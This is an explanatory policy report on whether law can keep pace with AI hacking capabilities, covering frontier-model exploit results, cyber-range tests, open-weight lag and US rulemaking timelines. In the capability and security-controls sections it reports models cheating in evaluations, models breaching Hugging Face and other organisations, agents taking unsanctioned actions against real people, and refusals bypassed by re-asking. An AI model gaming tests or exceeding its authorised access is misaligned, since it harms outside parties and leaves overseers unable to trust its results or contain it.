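# Whether regulation of AI cyber capabilities can keep pace with model development

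## What AI cyber capabilities are, and what it means for regulation to keep pace

An AI cyber capability is anything an AI model can do to find, exploit or fix weaknesses in computer systems. Governments care about these capabilities because hospitals, banks, power grids and armies run on software, and all sizable software has weaknesses. The most capable general AI models, called frontier models, have become very good at finding them, and developers release stronger models every few months. But an agency often takes years to write a binding regulation with public comment. Legislators, officials and developers disagree about whether law can keep up with the models, which steps in making law could go faster, and what should be done in the meantime.

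### Flaws, exploits and patches

Most programming mistakes do little harm, but some let a stranger make a machine do what its owner never permitted, such as revealing a password file or shutting down. These mistakes are called vulnerabilities. (NIST, the US standards agency, also counts weak security procedures in its glossary entry *vulnerability*.) Brooklyn College's course *Information Security* defines an exploit as a tool that misuses a vulnerability, and a patch as a tool or action that removes or reduces one. The software's maker writes the patch, but everyone who runs the software then has to install it, and many owners take weeks or months.

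A zero-day is a flaw that the people responsible for fixing it do not know about, so they have had no days to prepare. Once the flaw is public it becomes an N-day, as TechTarget's *zero-day (computer)* explains. An N-day is less dangerous for owners who patch at once, but it may be more dangerous for everyone else, because the patch shows attackers which lines of code to study. Axios reported in *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026) that, in research by the AI developer Anthropic, its model Claude Mythos Preview turned newly disclosed flaws into working exploits in hours, a job that had previously taken weeks.

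One flaw can pass through all of these stages. In 1998 the developers of OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, added code to handle a certain kind of network message. The code checked one end of a range of numbers in the message but not the other. By choosing the unchecked number carefully, an attacker could crash the machine remotely. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) report in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* that the mistake remained for 27 years until Mythos Preview found it. OpenBSD has since patched the flaw, which is now an N-day on any machine whose owner has not installed the update.

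### Why one model serves both attackers and defenders

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) distinguishes between discovering a vulnerability and developing an exploit for it. An attacker needs both skills. Because of how these models work, it is difficult for a developer to sell defenders the ability to discover vulnerabilities while withholding the ability to exploit them.

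Carlini and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, put a program and its source code in an isolated container and ask the model, in about a paragraph, to find a security flaw. The model reads the code, guesses where a flaw might be, runs the program to test the guess, and repeats. Its final output is either a statement that it found nothing or a bug report with a description of the flaw, steps to reproduce it, and a demonstration exploit. A maintainer needs that report to write a patch, but a criminal could use it to break in.

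The demonstration exploit also helps the defender, because maintainers lose a great deal of time to false alarms and a working exploit proves that the flaw is real. Epoch AI attributes Mythos Preview's low rate of false alarms partly to its skill at exploitation, so a model without that skill would be a worse tool for defence. According to Carlini and colleagues, the skill came with general gains in coding, reasoning and working unaided, not from separate training in hacking that Anthropic could have left out.

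Whether attackers or defenders benefit more depends on timing. Carlini and colleagues at Anthropic compare language models to fuzzers, programs that bombard software with random input until it crashes. Fuzzers did help attackers, as people had feared, but they are now a standard part of defence. The team expects language models to follow the same course, after a difficult period in which attackers might have the advantage. Anthropic sells the model and so has an interest in predicting a good outcome, but the precedent is a fair one. The difficult period is easier to document. On 7 April 2026, more than 99% of the flaws the team had found were still unpatched, partly because people were checking the reports by hand before sending them on. Finding flaws had become much easier, but fixing them still depended on how fast people could work. That spring, Britain's cyber agency warned of a "patch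 wave", according to The Record's *British cyber agency warns of looming ‘patch wave’*, and New Zealand's NCSC advised organisations in *Frontier AI* (2026) to assume that someone will break in.

These concerns reached the top of government in 2026. In April Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and gave it to a group of companies, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, rather than releasing it generally, so that they could repair their software first. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes the arrangement. In *Can Cybersecurity Policy Keep Up with AI?* (Tews, 2026), Kevin Frazier, a legal scholar at the University of Texas, said this "Mythos moment" brought a reckoning in the White House. On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order on AI and cybersecurity, and a week later Anthropic released the next model in the series. Bills followed in July. Three Republicans and three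 Democrats introduced one of them, the FRONTIER Act, in the House on 23 July, according to Rep. Jay Obernolte's office in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). By early December Congress still had no clear consensus on what a final law should include, the Associated Press reported in *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026).

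### What a rule could govern

"Regulating AI cyber capabilities" can mean at least five things, and a rule that comes too late for one may be in time for another.

A government could regulate the development of models by limiting or forbidding the training of systems above some level of ability. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a permanent ban on superintelligence, meaning AI beyond the human level. Such a rule would be easy to target because it would bind only a handful of companies, but it would prevent defensive uses as well as offensive ones.

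A legislature could regulate the release of models. *Mythos Fallout, U.S. Government Weighs AI Model Regulation* (Uren, 2026) compares two policies that companies have already tried, either of which could be made law. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview to chosen organisations. OpenAI released GPT-5.5, a model of similar ability, to all its customers, relied on safeguards to block dangerous requests, and relaxed them for security workers who proved their identity. But Uren also reports that Niels Provos, a former Google engineer, used older models, some of them open-weight, to rediscover bugs that Mythos had found. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its parameters, so anyone can run it and nobody can recall it. If an expert can find these bugs with older models, restricting the newest one mainly keeps the ability from novices. This is useful because novices are numerous, but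 it is less protection than the restriction appears to provide.

Rules on use are the oldest of the five. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 makes it a crime to enter a computer without authorisation, whether the intruder types the commands or has an AI agent do it. The June order therefore needed no new offence. Trump directed the Attorney General to prioritise enforcing existing criminal statutes (Rubin, Gass and colleagues, 2026, *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework*). Such a law is limited because it works after the break-in, and only on people prosecutors can identify and reach.

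Reporting rules require developers to tell the government what their models can do or what has gone wrong with them. The FRONTIER Act would cover incidents such as the theft of a model's parameters or a loss of control over the model, according to *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), from Rep. Lori Trahan's office. Reports don't stop attacks by themselves, but they give officials facts they now lack. Uren lists several, such as how many zero-days each new model finds, how severe they are, and whether vendors are patching them.

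Finally, a government can regulate the systems that models might attack instead of the models themselves. In the spring of 2026 CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, considered cutting the default deadline from three weeks to as little as three days for federal agencies to patch flaws that attackers are already exploiting. A rule like this doesn't refer to models or computing power, so a new model cannot fall outside its definitions. The deadline could still be too long if exploits arrive within hours. Uren favours faster patching but thinks organisations would gain more from basic security measures that reduce the danger from all flaws, including undiscovered ones.

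### The forms a rule can take

In the United States, a statute is a law that Congress or a state legislature passes. It can impose duties on anyone within the legislature's jurisdiction, and only another statute or a court can undo it. A regulation is a binding rule that an agency writes using power granted by a statute. The FRONTIER Act would give such power to a new official in the Department of Commerce. In the European Union, a regulation is itself legislation, which the Parliament and the Council of member states adopt, and an American would call it a statute. In China, government departments issue binding "measures" that serve many of the same purposes as US regulations.

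A president's executive order binds federal agencies, but it cannot put a new duty on a private company unless Congress has already granted that power. The June order stays well within that limit. The law firm Pillsbury (2026) notes that it expressly creates no mandatory licensing, and it lets developers choose whether to show the government their models early. Executive agencies can issue orders too. CISA's binding operational directives have the force of law for civilian federal agencies, and CISA can change a patch deadline without waiting for Congress.

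Guidance is official advice, such as New Zealand's to network defenders, that people can legally ignore. It is quick to write because it skips most of the rulemaking procedure. In *Law Proofing the Future*, Dickinson (2026) argues that agencies have come to rely on it for this reason, and that this makes them less open and accountable. A voluntary agreement goes further because named parties promise to do something. In September 2026, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia signed an accord with Trump that includes internal and external safety audits. No statute compels them to keep it. Companies can still face real pressure to join such agreements. Frazier, speaking to Tews, imagined a president publicly praising the companies that join a voluntary scheme and naming those that stay out.

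The forms of regulation that bind the most people generally take the longest to make. A government could address this by streamlining its procedures, but slow procedure is not the only difficulty.

### The pacing problem

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, gave an older statement of the difficulty in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). He argued that when a technology is young, society can still change it easily but does not know enough about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are plain, industries and habits have grown up around the technology and "control has become costly and slow", a line Genus and Stirling quote in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*. Even a legislature that could pass laws overnight would face this problem, known as Collingridge's dilemma, because it would still lack knowledge of the harms at the early stage.

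In 2011 the American legal scholar Gary Marchant wrote that technology was accelerating while legislatures, agencies and courts were, if anything, slowing down. As a result, some technologies fell under rules made for earlier ones, and others under no meaningful rules. Lawyers call this the pacing problem. Dickinson describes one of its causes, the "ossification" of US rule-making. Agencies must supply so much analysis, and fear lawsuits so much, that they write rules with a hypothetical judge in mind. Faster procedure would help with the pacing problem but not with Collingridge's, which it might worsen by making officials decide earlier, when they know less.

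The article *Social Control of Technological Risks* reviews forty years of environmental and safety regulation and finds a better record than Collingridge's dilemma would suggest. Governments did well when the technology was new but the way it caused harm was familiar, as with pollution from a new industrial process. AI hacking partly fits that description, since the effects of a break-in are well known. But it also fits one of the article's hard cases, capabilities that are diffuse and weakly defined. Even developers have trouble predicting what their models will be able to do. In March 2026 Anthropic wrote that its Claude Opus 4.6 was far better at finding flaws than at exploiting them, and a month later it announced a model that was very good at both.

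The good record also warrants caution because in most of these successes regulation lagged before it caught up. Millions of polluting cars, for example, were on the road before anyone cleaned them up. The article acknowledges that this counts as success only where the damage does not suddenly become irreversible. Owners eventually replace old cars, but a developer cannot recall the copies of a model's parameters after publishing them.

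Dickinson rejects the idea that law should try to keep pace with technology. He argues that general law against fraud, trespass and negligence already covers most new harms, and that laws written for one technology tend to become outdated and favour the large firms that help to draft them. He has a good case on the misuse of AI, as the continued reliance on a hacking statute from 1986 suggests. His case is weaker on rules for releasing models, which aim to prevent harm that no later lawsuit could reverse.

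### Three tests of keeping pace

"Keeping pace" is a loose phrase, and a rule can keep pace in one respect and fail in another. Three questions make it more exact:

Timing: is the rule in force before the capability is widely available?

Fit: does the rule still suit the technology when it takes effect?

Revision: can the rule be revised as fast as it goes out of date?

The date that counts for a regulation is when somebody must first comply with it, which may be long after it is signed. A capability is widely available when anyone who can pay for a model or download one can use that capability without vetting. By that standard, Mythos Preview was not widely available in April 2026. Provos's result makes the date of wide availability less clear, however, because an expert could already obtain part of the same capability.

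Whether a rule continues to suit the technology depends mostly on how it defines what it covers. Lawmakers have often used a threshold, such as the amount of computing power used to train a model. Frazier thinks this was once a reasonable proxy for risk but is becoming a poor one as open models approach the frontier. Vaguer wording lasts longer. Dickinson contrasts a posted speed limit with a ban on driving at an unreasonable speed. The number takes work to set and can become outdated, while the general standard adapts but leaves people unsure what is allowed until a court decides. A developer planning a release next month may well prefer even a poorly chosen number to that uncertainty.

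Rules are certain to fit the technology badly in places, so it matters that they can be revised. Genus and Stirling stress that Collingridge's own response to his dilemma was to keep options open and favour decisions that people can correct later. The hacking statute shows how slow correction can be. Congress widened it in 1996 to cover practically every computer on the internet. On one reading, this made it a crime for employees to break their office computer policy. The Supreme Court did not reject that reading until 2021.

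The three tests measure speed, not merit, so a foolish rule could pass them all. Passing one test can also make another harder to pass. Uren wants the government to watch and learn before it regulates, which would improve fit but worsen timing. A government that regulates early knows less when it writes the rule, so it depends more on revision. Suppose that a threshold identifies the dangerous models well for one year, and that amending it takes two. If the agency starts the amendment on the day the rule takes effect, the rule is out of date half the time. If the agency waits until the threshold stops working well, the rule is out of date two-thirds of the time. Both figures optimistically assume that every amendment is up to date when it takes effect.

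## How fast AI cyber capabilities grow and spread

Testers measure an AI model's hacking ability in three main ways. They give it tasks rated by how long human experts need for them, let it attack a simulated company network, or count the flaws it finds in real software. Only the timed tasks yield a doubling time, the period in which a measured capability doubles. Attacking a simulated network is closer to a real attack, and flaws in real software matter most to the people who run it, but neither test places successive models on one scale.

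### The length of task a model can complete

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that tests frontier models, has a suite of short hacking exercises in self-contained systems. It assigns each exercise the time a human expert would take. AISI timed experts on more than a third of the exercises and used experts' estimates for the rest. It uses a model's success rates to calculate the model's time horizon, which is the length of task at which the model succeeds with a chosen probability. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from May 2026, gives the example of Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model that would succeed 80% of the time at tasks that take an expert 16 minutes.

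AISI then fits an exponential curve to the horizons of the best models at each date. If the horizon is h today and doubles every T months, then after t months it is h × 2^(t/T). Over a year, horizons grow 2.8-fold if T is eight months and eightfold if T is four months.

In November 2025, AISI estimated that the time horizons of AI models on cyber tasks were doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had cut the estimate to 4.7 months for the period since late 2024, when the first reasoning models appeared (these work through a problem step by step before answering). Leaving out any one model gives an estimate between 4.1 and 5.0 months. The doubling time is similar for software engineering tasks. AISI calculated it as 4.2 months using results from METR, a research non-profit, or 4 months with Mythos Preview included. *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons* gives a doubling time of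 9.8 months since 2019, but 5.7 months for models since 2024.

All of these figures may now understate the pace of growth. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, both from April 2026, did much better than the trend predicted, and AISI could not tell whether they were an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend. AISI also could not measure the jump well, because the suite had too few hard tasks. The longest task takes an expert 12 hours, only six take eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt.

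The length of a horizon also depends on how many tokens (fragments of text that a model reads or writes) the testers allow. AISI allows 2.5 million per task, because without a limit the newest models succeed so often that it cannot calculate a horizon. In *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, a budget of 10 million tokens raises the 50% horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex from 3.1 to 10.5 hours. At a doubling time of 5.7 months, model development would take about ten months to produce the same gain. An attacker who can pay for more tokens could therefore be most of a year ahead of the published horizon. AISI has since found that the choice of limit also changes how fast the frontier appears to move. It has also found models cheating in all of its cyber evaluations, so a high score needs checking before anyone relies on it.

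### From The Last Ones to Zero Energy

AISI uses simulated networks, called cyber ranges, to test whether a model can plan and sustain a whole attack. One range, The Last Ones, represents a small, weakly defended company with about 20 machines. AISI built a 32-step attack route through it and estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. Models get credit for the steps they finish even if they get stuck, so AISI can compare weak models as well as strong ones. But no one actively defends the network, and the model starts with access to it and is not penalized for setting off alarms.

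In April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, a cyber range. AISI soon tested a newer version of the same model, which completed that range in 6 of 10 attempts. It was also the first to complete a second range, Cooling Tower, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. A regulation that applied only when a company announced a new model would have missed these gains.

AISI then spent five months building a harder cyber range, Zero Energy, which simulates a company that does sensitive commercial research and has no deliberately planted route for an attacker. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes a network with separate corporate, management and research zones, single sign-on, a dedicated workstation for administrators, and protective software on individual machines. AISI predicted that no model released in 2026 would get through,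 according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

On 1 December 2026, AISI reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* that two OpenAI models had solved the Zero Energy cybersecurity simulation in every completed run. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, and an infrastructure fault stopped another, as Mathur notes in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The median run took GPT-6.2 Astra 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

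Several conditions made this easier than a real attack. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, as well as one set of Windows protections that worked badly in the simulation. The systems had no patches from September 2026 or later. Automated protection was running, but no security team, human or AI, was watching the network or responding. A misconfigured router gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI had intended, though they had no login credentials. The result therefore shows what the models can do after an attacker has gained a foothold, but does not show whether they could have got in from outside. AISI plans to test both starting positions in the next version.

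Even so, the models in the December test had to find their own route, whereas the model in April followed one that the designers had put there. They did this by forming hypotheses, running experiments and building tools, which AISI had not seen in its earlier ranges. The two networks differ too much for anyone to calculate a rate of progress from them, but the failed prediction is still informative because AISI, whose job is to test these models, expected its network to withstand them into 2027.

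### Flaws in real software

Testers can give a model real programs instead of artificial networks and count the flaws that people confirm. Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, fixed 271 vulnerabilities after getting access to Mythos Preview, as Uren notes. ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* reports that two British government pilots used frontier AI to help find and fix more than 1,000 vulnerabilities in government systems.

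Such counts are hard to compare because they depend on which program the testers chose, how long they searched and how serious a flaw had to be. They also omit the failures. Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* argues that, without the rate of false alarms in Mythos's unfiltered output, nobody can tell whether the published examples are typical. It also says that models do best on software that resembles their training data, such as big browsers and the Linux kernel, and probably worst on medical devices and industrial controls. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company that tried Mythos Preview, found it clearly better than earlier models, which tend to report bugs whether or not the code has any.

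Models can also score well on tests by remembering code from training. The testing company Irregular planted flaws in open-source code and asked GLM-5.3, a Chinese open-weight model, to find them. In about 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined, the model had drawn on code it remembered from training, according to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026). Tests built on old, public flaws may have the same problem. ExploitBench, a benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University, uses 41 known flaws in the part of Google Chrome that runs scripts. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on it, but noze's *GPT-6 Astra* notes that the model scored 39% on a version rebuilt with flaws from the previous three months. The newer flaws may be harder, but either way, the perfect score is weak evidence of how the model would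 do on current software.

### How far behind open-weight models are

OpenAI planned to offer GPT-6 Astra to all its paying users within days of the first release. Those users get the model with safeguards and on OpenAI's own servers, where the company can monitor them and cut them off. People who run an open-weight model face none of these controls. The lag between the best closed models and open-weight models is therefore roughly the time defenders have before anyone can use a capability without a company controlling access.

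Testers estimate how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones by finding the older closed model whose scores an open-weight model matches and counting the months between the two releases. AISI did this for GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, and DeepSeek V4-Pro in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026). Alexander Barry used an index of cyber capability from the research group Epoch AI in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. Anthropic tested GLM-5.3 against its own models, as Kumari (2026) reports in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*.

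| Test | Open-weight model | Closed model with similar results | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short tasks (AISI) | GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 4 months |
| Short tasks (AISI) | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 5 months |
| The Last Ones (AISI) | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 | just under 7 months |
| Time horizons (*Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*) | GLM-5 | closed frontier | 5.7 months |
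| Epoch AI's cyber index (Barry) | GLM-5.3 (August 2026) | closed frontier | 6–7 months |
| Full exploits on ExploitBench (Kumari) | GLM-5.3 | Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) | about 4 months |

AISI measured a lag of six to ten months through most of 2025, so the gap has since narrowed. It is wider on long attacks than on short tasks, though AISI gives the long-attack results less weight because it has only a few ranges to test them on. Price does little to slow the spread. At list prices, a full attempt at a range cost about $85 with Claude Opus, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek's model sometimes refused a task, but AISI got past the refusals by asking again.

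In August, an open-weight model appeared to come close to matching the jump that closed models had made in April, although July's test results had given reason to doubt that this would happen soon. In July, AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), on a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot. Kimi K3 scored 32.2% on ExploitBench, against 76.2% for the leading US models, and never achieved a full exploit on any of the 41 flaws. The US models did so on 20, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. In Anthropic's tests, Zhipu's GLM-5.3, which came out in August, produced full exploits in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 of 410 for Anthropic's own restricted model, Mythos Preview. Anthropic competes with Zhipu and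 gains if governments worry about open-weight models, but these figures are also unflattering to Mythos Preview.

### Older models in expert hands

*Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?* explains that Anthropic's argument for restricting Mythos Preview depends on older models being unable to do the same work. Niels Provos, a former Google engineer, tested this assumption with a program that divides the search for flaws among several AI agents (*Finding Zero-Days with Any Model*, 2026). A coordinating agent uses a written log to decide which agent works next, so the agents can resume a long investigation without remembering all of it.

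Provos began with the 27-year-old OpenBSD flaw because he had added the faulty code in 1998. Claude Sonnet 4.6 found the mistake by reading the code but did not demonstrate it. Provos then manually guided the stronger Opus 4.6 until it reproduced the crash on a test machine.

This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because Provos knew where the flaw was, and knowing where to look seems to be a large part of finding a flaw. Semgrep, which sells code-scanning tools, tested this in *Needles and haystacks*. Given the whole file containing the same bug, Opus 4.6 missed it in all eight attempts. When Semgrep split the file into separate functions, Opus 4.6 picked out the right one in seven of eight.

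In a later run that is harder to dismiss, Provos gave his program a different, widely used library and switched the model to the open-weight GLM 5.1. Without further steering, it found an unreported flaw that had been there for 18 years. He still needed Claude Opus 4.7 and his own expertise to judge how serious the flaw was, and Opus refused to finish building an exploit. A search cost about $30 with Sonnet, a similar amount with GLM 5.1, and about $150 with Opus. A smaller model he tried could not run the program at all. "Any model" is therefore an exaggeration, but the ability to find flaws had spread sooner than the ability to exploit them, and an expert could find some serious flaws with an open-weight model in the same spring that Anthropic was restricting Mythos Preview.

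### What established security controls can contain

Many security professionals doubt that any of this leads to disaster, and *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable* (Johnson, 2026) collects their arguments. Juan Andres Guerrero-Saade of the security company SentinelOne objects to the leap from AI that can hack things to AI that controls everything. Matt Hartman, a former official at CISA, says companies can monitor AI agents, limit their permissions and detect odd behaviour, with some loss of speed and capability. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had warned of a swarm of AI agents able to take over the internet within 6 to 12 months. Ciaran Martin, who used to run Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), calls this "not a credible warning" because Amodei did not explain how the swarm would persist or escape the police.

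Some of the test results support them. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares that model with GPT-5.6 Sol. The success rate in finding and exploiting flaws rose from 85% for Sol to 100% for Astra, but the rate in evading detection rose only from 51% to 52%. Irregular also found that Astra's successes did not extend to fully hardened targets. In Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*, Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, likewise said that the December result does not show that a model could evade a capable security team.

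But the argument holds only if somebody has installed the controls and is watching. Zero Energy, the simulated network, had many of the standard controls, and the models got through when nobody was responding. Haigh thinks it may be more secure than many real networks. He admits that his advice is familiar, but it includes taking old systems offline if they can't be patched and fixing vulnerabilities within hours, which is much faster than an organisation that takes weeks to install an update.

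AI companies have had trouble containing their own models. OpenAI admitted that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and reached its production database, ITPro reports. Four versions of Claude breached other organisations' systems. During a routine cyber test at AISI, AI agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. Hartman could fairly describe these incidents as failures to use known controls, but they are still a bad sign for a local hospital, which has fewer experts than OpenAI. After the summer's incidents, the NCSC said that security fundamentals remained essential but that detection after the fact would not be enough.

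A second assumption, that AI only speeds up familiar attacks, is harder to maintain because the Astra models did original research inside Zero Energy. The NCSC's head, Richard Horne, made a similar claim in April 2026, saying that the new models were "not finding new attacks", as Clarke reports in *Top cybersecurity chief warns of AI dangers*. He took the same view at the launch of the agency's annual review, according to Professional Security's *Comment on NCSC 'unprecedented' review*, but also warned that attackers could now exploit long-tolerated flaws on an unimaginable scale.

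Matt Tait, formerly of the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ, argues that the most capable models cannot escape and run outside data centres, because the machines they need exist only there. Provos's trouble with a small model fits this. But Tait is describing a model that copies itself, and a criminal can rent machines in a data centre. The sceptics' case is good against predictions of an apocalypse and reasonable for networks with an alert security team, but much weaker for the many organisations that have neither the team nor the controls.

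### Ranges for growth and spread

A fair estimate is that the length of the cyber tasks that models can complete doubles every four to six months. The lower end comes from METR's results and the fastest version of AISI's estimate, and the upper end rounds up the 5.7 months in *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*. The older figures of eight months or more include a period of slower growth. If the range is wrong, the true doubling time is probably shorter, because AISI's timed tasks can no longer measure the best models properly.

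The evidence supports an open-weight lag of four to seven months. GPT-6.2 Astra was released in November 2026, so a comparable open-weight model would appear between March and June 2027. AISI also expects that such models may appear in 2027, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves Britain’s toughest cyber test*.

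## How a US regulation is made with public comment, and how long it takes

In March 2022 Congress passed the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA). It ordered CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, to write a regulation requiring hospitals, power companies and other important organisations to report serious cyber incidents within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24 hours. The regulation will probably take effect in early 2027, according to National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026). That is almost five years after the law passed, and about when an open-weight model may match GPT-6.2 Astra. CIRCIA does not regulate AI models, but it is a useful example because it concerns cyber attacks and Congress set deadlines for the regulation.

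### From statute to proposed rule

Once a statute gives an agency the power to make a rule, the agency must follow the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, whose usual procedure is notice and comment. The agency publishes a proposed rule, anyone may submit written comments, and the agency responds to them when it publishes the final rule. Congress and successive presidents have since added analyses and reviews to these steps. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, analyzed the process in *Federal Rulemaking* (2009), a study of then-recent rules.

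Agency staff start work on a rule long before the public sees it. They gather data, outline the options and ask managers to approve the project. Officials told GAO that this stage has no fixed length and is sometimes a major part of the rulemaking process. An agency may also publish an advance notice to ask for public comment before it drafts a rule.

Lawyers, economists and subject specialists then write the rule and a preamble that gives the reasons for it. If the rule is likely to affect the economy by $100 million or more a year, an executive order requires most agencies to weigh the costs and benefits of the alternatives. The Regulatory Flexibility Act requires agencies to examine the effect on small businesses, and the Paperwork Reduction Act requires them to get White House approval before demanding new information from the public. Officials told GAO that complying with these two long-standing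 statutes took more work than anything the White House had added since 2003. A rule that made AI developers report their test results would normally need approval under the paperwork law.

The agency next sends any significant draft to the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), part of the White House budget office, which normally has 90 days to review it. GAO followed 12 rules through this review. Ten of them changed, including four in which the text of the regulation itself changed. For example, a draft rule on dietary supplements required companies to keep reserve samples for three years, and the review cut this to two.

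OIRA's formal reviews account for little of the total time it takes to make a rule, though people who complain about slow regulation often blame OIRA. Legal Planet's *The Slow Pace of Rulemaking* puts the reviews' share at 3% to 9% for the most economically important rules, based on five years between 2002 and 2012. The true share must be somewhat larger, because these figures omit informal negotiations and the time agencies spend preparing for the review. Some reviews also run far past the time limit. A study in *Regulation*, the magazine of the libertarian Cato Institute, reports that one worker-safety rule was under review at OIRA for three years.

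Congress gave CISA until 15 March 2024 to publish its proposal, according to Mondaq's *CISA Reopens Comment Opportunity On Cyber Incident Reporting Requirements* (2026). CISA published it on 4 April, less than three weeks late. So more than two years passed before anyone outside the government could comment on a draft. Such a long drafting period is normal. For most of the 16 rules that GAO studied in detail, writing the proposal took at least as long as getting from the proposal to the final rule. Abolishing public comment would therefore save less time than a government might expect.

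### From comments to a rule in force

The comment period is short. In 2024 the Department of Commerce allowed 30 days for comments on one AI proposal and 90 days on another. Dealing with the comments takes much longer. The agency must either change the rule or explain in the final version why it did not. If the changes are large, it may have to redo its analyses or publish a supplementary proposal. Officials at the Department of Transportation told GAO that they usually needed about a year and a half from the end of the comment period to the final rule. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets, sometimes went from proposal to final rule in six months, perhaps partly because OIRA did not review its rules at the time.

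OIRA reviews a significant rule a second time before publication. The public cannot see the draft at this stage. But the law firm Wiley told its clients in *Last Call for Public Comment on DHS Cyber Incident Reporting Rules* that companies and trade associations can ask to meet White House officials during the review, and that many final drafts clear this review in a few weeks.

An ordinary rule can take effect no sooner than 30 days after publication, according to JD Supra. Major rules, meaning those with large economic effects, must wait 60 days so that Congress has time to consider them, according to a 2026 GAO report. Opponents can then sue. The Supreme Court, for instance, ruled against the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) over its mercury rule because of how the agency had treated costs. GAO and the Cato Institute's magazine both count time only until the final rule is published,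 so their figures leave out any time in court.

Only some of these steps have a set length. If the two White House reviews take three weeks each, the comment period is 30 days and the rule waits 30 days before taking effect, these steps take about three and a half months. With two full 90-day reviews, 90 days for comments and a 60-day wait, they take eleven months. The rest of the time goes to gathering data, drafting, negotiating and answering comments, and no procedural law fixes how long that work lasts.

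### Why the CIRCIA rule is late

CIRCIA gave CISA 18 months from the proposal, until October 2025, to finish the rule. CISA estimated that the proposed rule would cover about 316,000 organisations in 16 sectors, according to Mondaq's *CIRCIA Rule Advances, Bringing New Cyber Reporting Requirements Closer* (2026). Commenters objected that CISA would be overwhelmed by reports of minor incidents, and that many companies already had to report to other agencies.

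CISA missed the October deadline and set a new target of May 2026. It attributed the delay to the volume of comments and a wish to streamline the requirements, according to Hunton's *CISA Plans to Finalize Cyber Incident Reporting Regulations in September 2026* (2026). In February 2026 the agency announced further consultation through online town halls from 9 March to 2 April. It had to postpone them to 15–18 June because funding for its parent department, Homeland Security, lapsed. More than 1,200 people took part. In July the government's regulatory agenda gave September as the new date, as MeriTalk's *CISA Eyes September Date for Final Cyber Incident Reporting Rule* (2026) reported.

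CISA also missed its September date. It sent the final draft to OIRA on 1 October, and the review was still under way on 11 November, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form* (2026). If OIRA uses its full 90 days, it will finish on 30 December. If CISA then publishes the rule immediately and it takes effect 60 days later, it would bind companies from around 1 March 2027.

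The draft reached OIRA almost twelve months after the statutory deadline, and most of that delay seems to come from the public comments and from what CISA decided to do about them. CISA attributed the first slip, from October to May, to the comments and to its own wish to simplify the rule. The funding lapse postponed the last town hall by eleven weeks, from 2 April to 18 June, which is about a fifth of the total delay. The lapse may account for even less, because Wiley had predicted in February, before the town halls were postponed, that they would push the rule past May.

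CISA caused part of the delay itself. A narrower proposal would have drawn fewer objections, and the agency spent some of the time after April 2024 repairing choices it had made before then. In September 2026, the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, said that "a lot of attention" had gone into making the rule fit existing requirements, according to Federal News Network's *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting* (2026). This was one of commenters' main requests.

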